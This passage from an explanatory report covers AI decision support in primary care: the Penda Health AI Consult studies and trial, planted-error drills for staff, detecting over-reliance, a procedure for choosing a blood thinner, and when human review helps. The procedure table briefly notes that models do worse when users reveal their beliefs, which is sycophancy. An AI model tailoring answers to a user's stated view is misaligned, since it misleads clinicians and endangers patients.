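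The medical equivalent might be an assistant that collects a patient's kidney tests, current medicines and allergies before the doctor chooses a drug. This should reduce anchoring, since the assistant gives no early answer. But the choice of what to display can also mislead, and a doctor may overlook whatever the display leaves out. Building such a system also requires detailed knowledge of one kind of decision, so it handles a much narrower range of tasks than a chat assistant.

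### Checking in the background

All of these remedies depend on someone asking the assistant the right question. An assistant that checks every case in the background can catch a problem nobody thought to ask about. Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses one called AI Consult. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year of supervised practice.

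When a clinical officer fills in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the program sends the record so far to GPT-4o, which rates it green, yellow or red. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they can still leave the decision unchanged. In an earlier version, clinicians had to click a button to ask for feedback, and they did so in only about 60 per cent of visits.

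#### The first study

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the tool in 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Half of the clinicians in each clinic received it, effectively at random. The paper reports 39,849 visits, although the visits in its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors reviewed the records of 5,666 visits for errors, without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

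| Type of error | Relative reduction in first month | Relative reduction after active rollout began |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

In the later period, the tool prevented roughly one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. These benefits are large because errors were common. The published figures imply that, in visits where the tool wasn't used, reviewers found a diagnostic error about a third of the time and a treatment error more than half the time.

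During the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. Managers noticed that clinicians who could see the tool's red warnings left them unresolved almost as often as colleagues who couldn't. They appointed experienced users to coach others, showed all clinicians how their rate of unresolved warnings compared with their colleagues', and praised those who used the tool well. The share of visits with an unresolved warning then fell from 35–40 per cent to 20 per cent, while it stayed at about 40 per cent in the comparison group. The coaching probably helped, but engineers had also made the tool faster and corrected unsuitable warnings during the first month, so it is impossible to tell from this study how much each change contributed.

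Rewarding clinicians for clearing warnings could also teach them to follow the tool when it is wrong. Korom and colleagues found no case in which its advice caused harm, but they looked for harm mainly through staff safety reports, of which there were only 12.

Reviewers found a diagnostic error in 20.5 per cent of visits where the tool's last rating of the diagnosis was green, and a treatment error in 33.6 per cent of visits where its last rating of the treatment was green. Errors were more common after yellow and red ratings, so the colours were informative, but a clinician who took green as proof of a good decision would miss many mistakes.

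The benefit to patients was unclear. When Penda called patients eight days later, 3.8 per cent of those in the AI group and 4.3 per cent of the others said they were not feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant, and Penda got answers from fewer than 40 per cent of patients. The median visit also took longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the reviewers and took part in the analysis and reporting. Several of its employees co-wrote the paper. The reviewers weren't told which group each record came from, which limits the bias this could introduce. But they judged only written records, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care.

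#### The randomised trial

A later trial was more independent. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, followed 9,691 patients at Penda's 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the research. Two of the researchers did hold stock options in Penda.

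The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2 per cent of patients with the tool and 2.0 per cent without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the difference could be due to chance (95 per cent confidence interval from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher). They designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

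Experts who reviewed 2,000 records did find better diagnoses, treatment plans and notes in the AI group. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), a news release from a research centre involved in the trial, describes this as better clinical decision-making. But as in the first study, the reviewers judged what clinicians had written down.

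For the trial, experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts (serious warnings) and rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Under-reliance therefore seems to have been the larger problem at Penda, whereas the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial lost points by accepting planted errors. A hospital needs to know whether its staff rely on the assistant too little or too much before it chooses a remedy, because a warning to be more sceptical would probably have made matters worse at Penda.

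This trial used no incentives to follow the advice, which may partly explain why so much of it had no effect. Some clinicians in the comparison group may also have learned from using the tool in the first study, which had ended only four days earlier. That would make the tool look less useful than it is.

An average over common illnesses can also hide rare but important benefits. Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her recognise a possible heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. One case can't show how often the tool helps in this way, and a 14-day follow-up might not capture the benefit.

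The tool cost about four US cents per patient to run. It is unclear how much time it adds, because the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups of the trial, whereas consultation lengths differed between groups in the first study. The clinics also needed electronic records, fast connections and staff to adjust the warnings.

### Training and drills

AI-literacy courses try to correct mistaken beliefs about what assistants can do. It is useful for a doctor to know that a model can invent a dose, but the doctor still has to work out which doses are invented. Such training did not fully protect the physicians in Qazi's trial. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research suggesting that prompts given when a decision is being made improve diagnosis more than general education about bias does. A course is still a sensible minimum, partly because it can teach people to give the assistant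 all the relevant details of a case.

Telling pilots they were accountable made no significant difference in the cockpit study by Mosier and colleagues. Combining rewards with immediate feedback worked better for Shaw and Nave's participants, and a hospital can provide feedback more easily than it can pay for each right answer.

Drills with planted errors would provide it. Airports already do something similar by inserting images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of luggage and telling the screener straight afterwards. A hospital could run a drill as follows:

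1. Choose past cases for which the right decision is known, and write realistic assistant replies to them.
2. Make most of the replies right. Plant wrong claims in some, and leave an important point out of others.
3. Have staff work at their normal pace, with access to the records and reference books they normally use.
4. After each case, show them the error and where they could have found it.
5. Measure how often they accepted right advice as well as how often they rejected wrong advice.

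Without the last step, a drill could reward people for distrusting everything. The cases should be simulated or already closed, because planting errors in the care of real patients would be dangerous.

A drill can assess a department more precisely than an individual. If 40 doctors each meet five planted errors and together catch 120 of the 200, the department's rate is 60 per cent, plus or minus about 7 points. A single doctor who catches three of five might have a long-run rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent, so managers should not rank staff on such a result. No one has tested whether drills reduce errors in later work with language models. Drills resemble Joint Activity Testing, which measures how a person and an AI perform together, but they also aim to teach staff.

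### Detecting over-reliance during a chat

A system could also monitor users for signs that they have stopped checking its answers. Liu and colleagues recorded the mouse and keyboard activity of 77 people, recruited from two universities, while they worked with a GPT-4 assistant to rank items by their usefulness for survival, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers planted plausible false statements in the assistant's replies and counted how many reached the participants' final answers.

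People who accepted fewer errors tended to read the task carefully at the start and edit what they pasted, while those who accepted more tended to skip that reading, copy whole sections and return repeatedly to the assistant's replies. Some people hesitated and asked the assistant further questions but still adopted the false statement, so asking the same assistant again is a poor substitute for checking another source.

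These are correlations, so making someone read the task for longer might not make them better at finding errors. An experienced doctor may copy a paragraph quickly because she already knows it is right. The participants also had a time limit that made them need the assistant, and few workplaces would deliberately impose such a limit.

False alarms would be another problem, as they are for the sepsis alarm described earlier. If over-reliance occurred in 5 per cent of chats, and a detector flagged 70 per cent of those chats and 20 per cent of the rest, fewer than one warning in six would be correct. That error rate may be acceptable if the warning only prompts the user to open a source, but not if a manager uses it to discipline staff. Staff who know that software is recording their keystrokes may also avoid the approved assistant.

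### A procedure for one high-stakes query

Suppose a hospital doctor must choose a blood thinner for a patient with a clot in the lung and badly impaired kidneys. The wrong drug or dose could cause a fatal bleed. The procedure below combines several of the remedies, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Step | What it should prevent | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down a choice, the reasons for it and what would change it | Anchoring on the assistant's answer | Experimental but mixed: it helped lay people resist wrong advice and gave doctors no overall advantage |
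| 2. Give the assistant the whole case in one message, without the choice, and ask what is missing | Lost facts and sycophancy | Experiments show that models do worse when facts arrive gradually or users reveal their beliefs; the exact wording is untested |
| 3. Check each claim that could change the decision against the patient's record or a drug guide | Wrong advice accepted | Partly experimental: sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, but people often leave them unopened |
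| 4. Record the question, the reply, the model version, what was checked and what remains doubtful | Lost provenance | Reasoning |
| 5. Have a second reader judge the evidence before seeing the conclusion | Repeated errors and empty approval | Reasoning, with indirect support from experiments on anchoring |

The doctor first writes that she would use drug A at a reduced dose. She then gives the assistant the patient's weight, kidney results, other medicines and history of bleeding. The assistant recommends drug B, because drug A can build up when the kidneys fail, and suggests a dose for drug B.

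She opens the drug guide and confirms the point about A. But for someone with this patient's kidney results, the guide gives a lower dose of B than the assistant did, so the assistant has corrected her choice of drug but got the dose wrong. If she had only compared the two answers, she might have accepted both parts of its advice.

Her note should state that the assistant suggested B, that the guide supports it, and that the dose came from the guide. She then sends a pharmacist the record and the question, without her conclusion, and asks for a review. The pharmacist should not simply put the same question to the same assistant. If the pharmacist reaches a different answer, they compare their evidence. If they still disagree, they call a specialist.

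The procedure might take 15 minutes, mostly for the source check and the second reader. That is reasonable for a decision that could kill someone, but not for every routine prescription question. If the patient is deteriorating quickly, the doctor should follow the hospital's emergency protocol and consult the assistant later, if at all.

### When another human check is the wrong remedy

A human check can introduce errors as well as remove them. Suppose a reviewer corrects 30 per cent of an assistant's wrong decisions but also overturns 2 per cent of its right ones. The table shows the result for 1,000 decisions.

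| Assistant's accuracy | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 18 | 12 fewer errors |
| 95% | 15 | 19 | 4 more errors |
| 99% | 3 | 20 | 17 more errors |

If all errors are equally harmful, this reviewer helps only if the assistant is right less than about 94 per cent of the time. The hospital could give the reviewer better evidence, send them only doubtful cases or remove the check. Adding a second reviewer with the same weaknesses would be a poor use of resources.

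Removing the assistant is the better choice when checking its answer takes as long as doing the work. If a nurse needs four minutes to look up a dose in a guide and just as long to check the assistant's dose there, the assistant saves her no time and gives her an answer she may be tempted to use unchecked. Removing it also makes sense when people do well alone and its errors are severe and hard to recognise, as in the earlier example of the hospital pharmacist.

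The case for letting an assistant decide alone rests on evidence that some systems now outperform doctors on written cases. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, describes a study in which OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 complex cases. Twenty internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9 per cent of a 302-case subset. The magazine also describes a study in which a Microsoft system reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, but the physicians could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

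Such results don't justify letting a chat assistant treat patients by itself. In these cases, someone had already collected the facts and written them down, a step at which many members of the public failed in Bean and colleagues' trial. Even at Penda, where trained clinicians entered the information, the assistant often gave a green rating despite an error.

Letting the system decide alone suits narrower tasks, in which it receives complete information, the organisation has measured the system's errors on its own cases, and someone can reverse a mistake before it does much harm. Sorting routine requests for repeat prescriptions might qualify, with unusual requests going to a pharmacist. The pharmacist would then spend her time on cases that need her knowledge, instead of approving hundreds of requests that are almost always right.

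The hospital would still have to audit a random sample of the decisions that nobody reviews. If it examines 300 and finds no serious errors, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 100. If even one serious error in 1,000 would be unacceptable, it would need to examine about 3,000 and find none.
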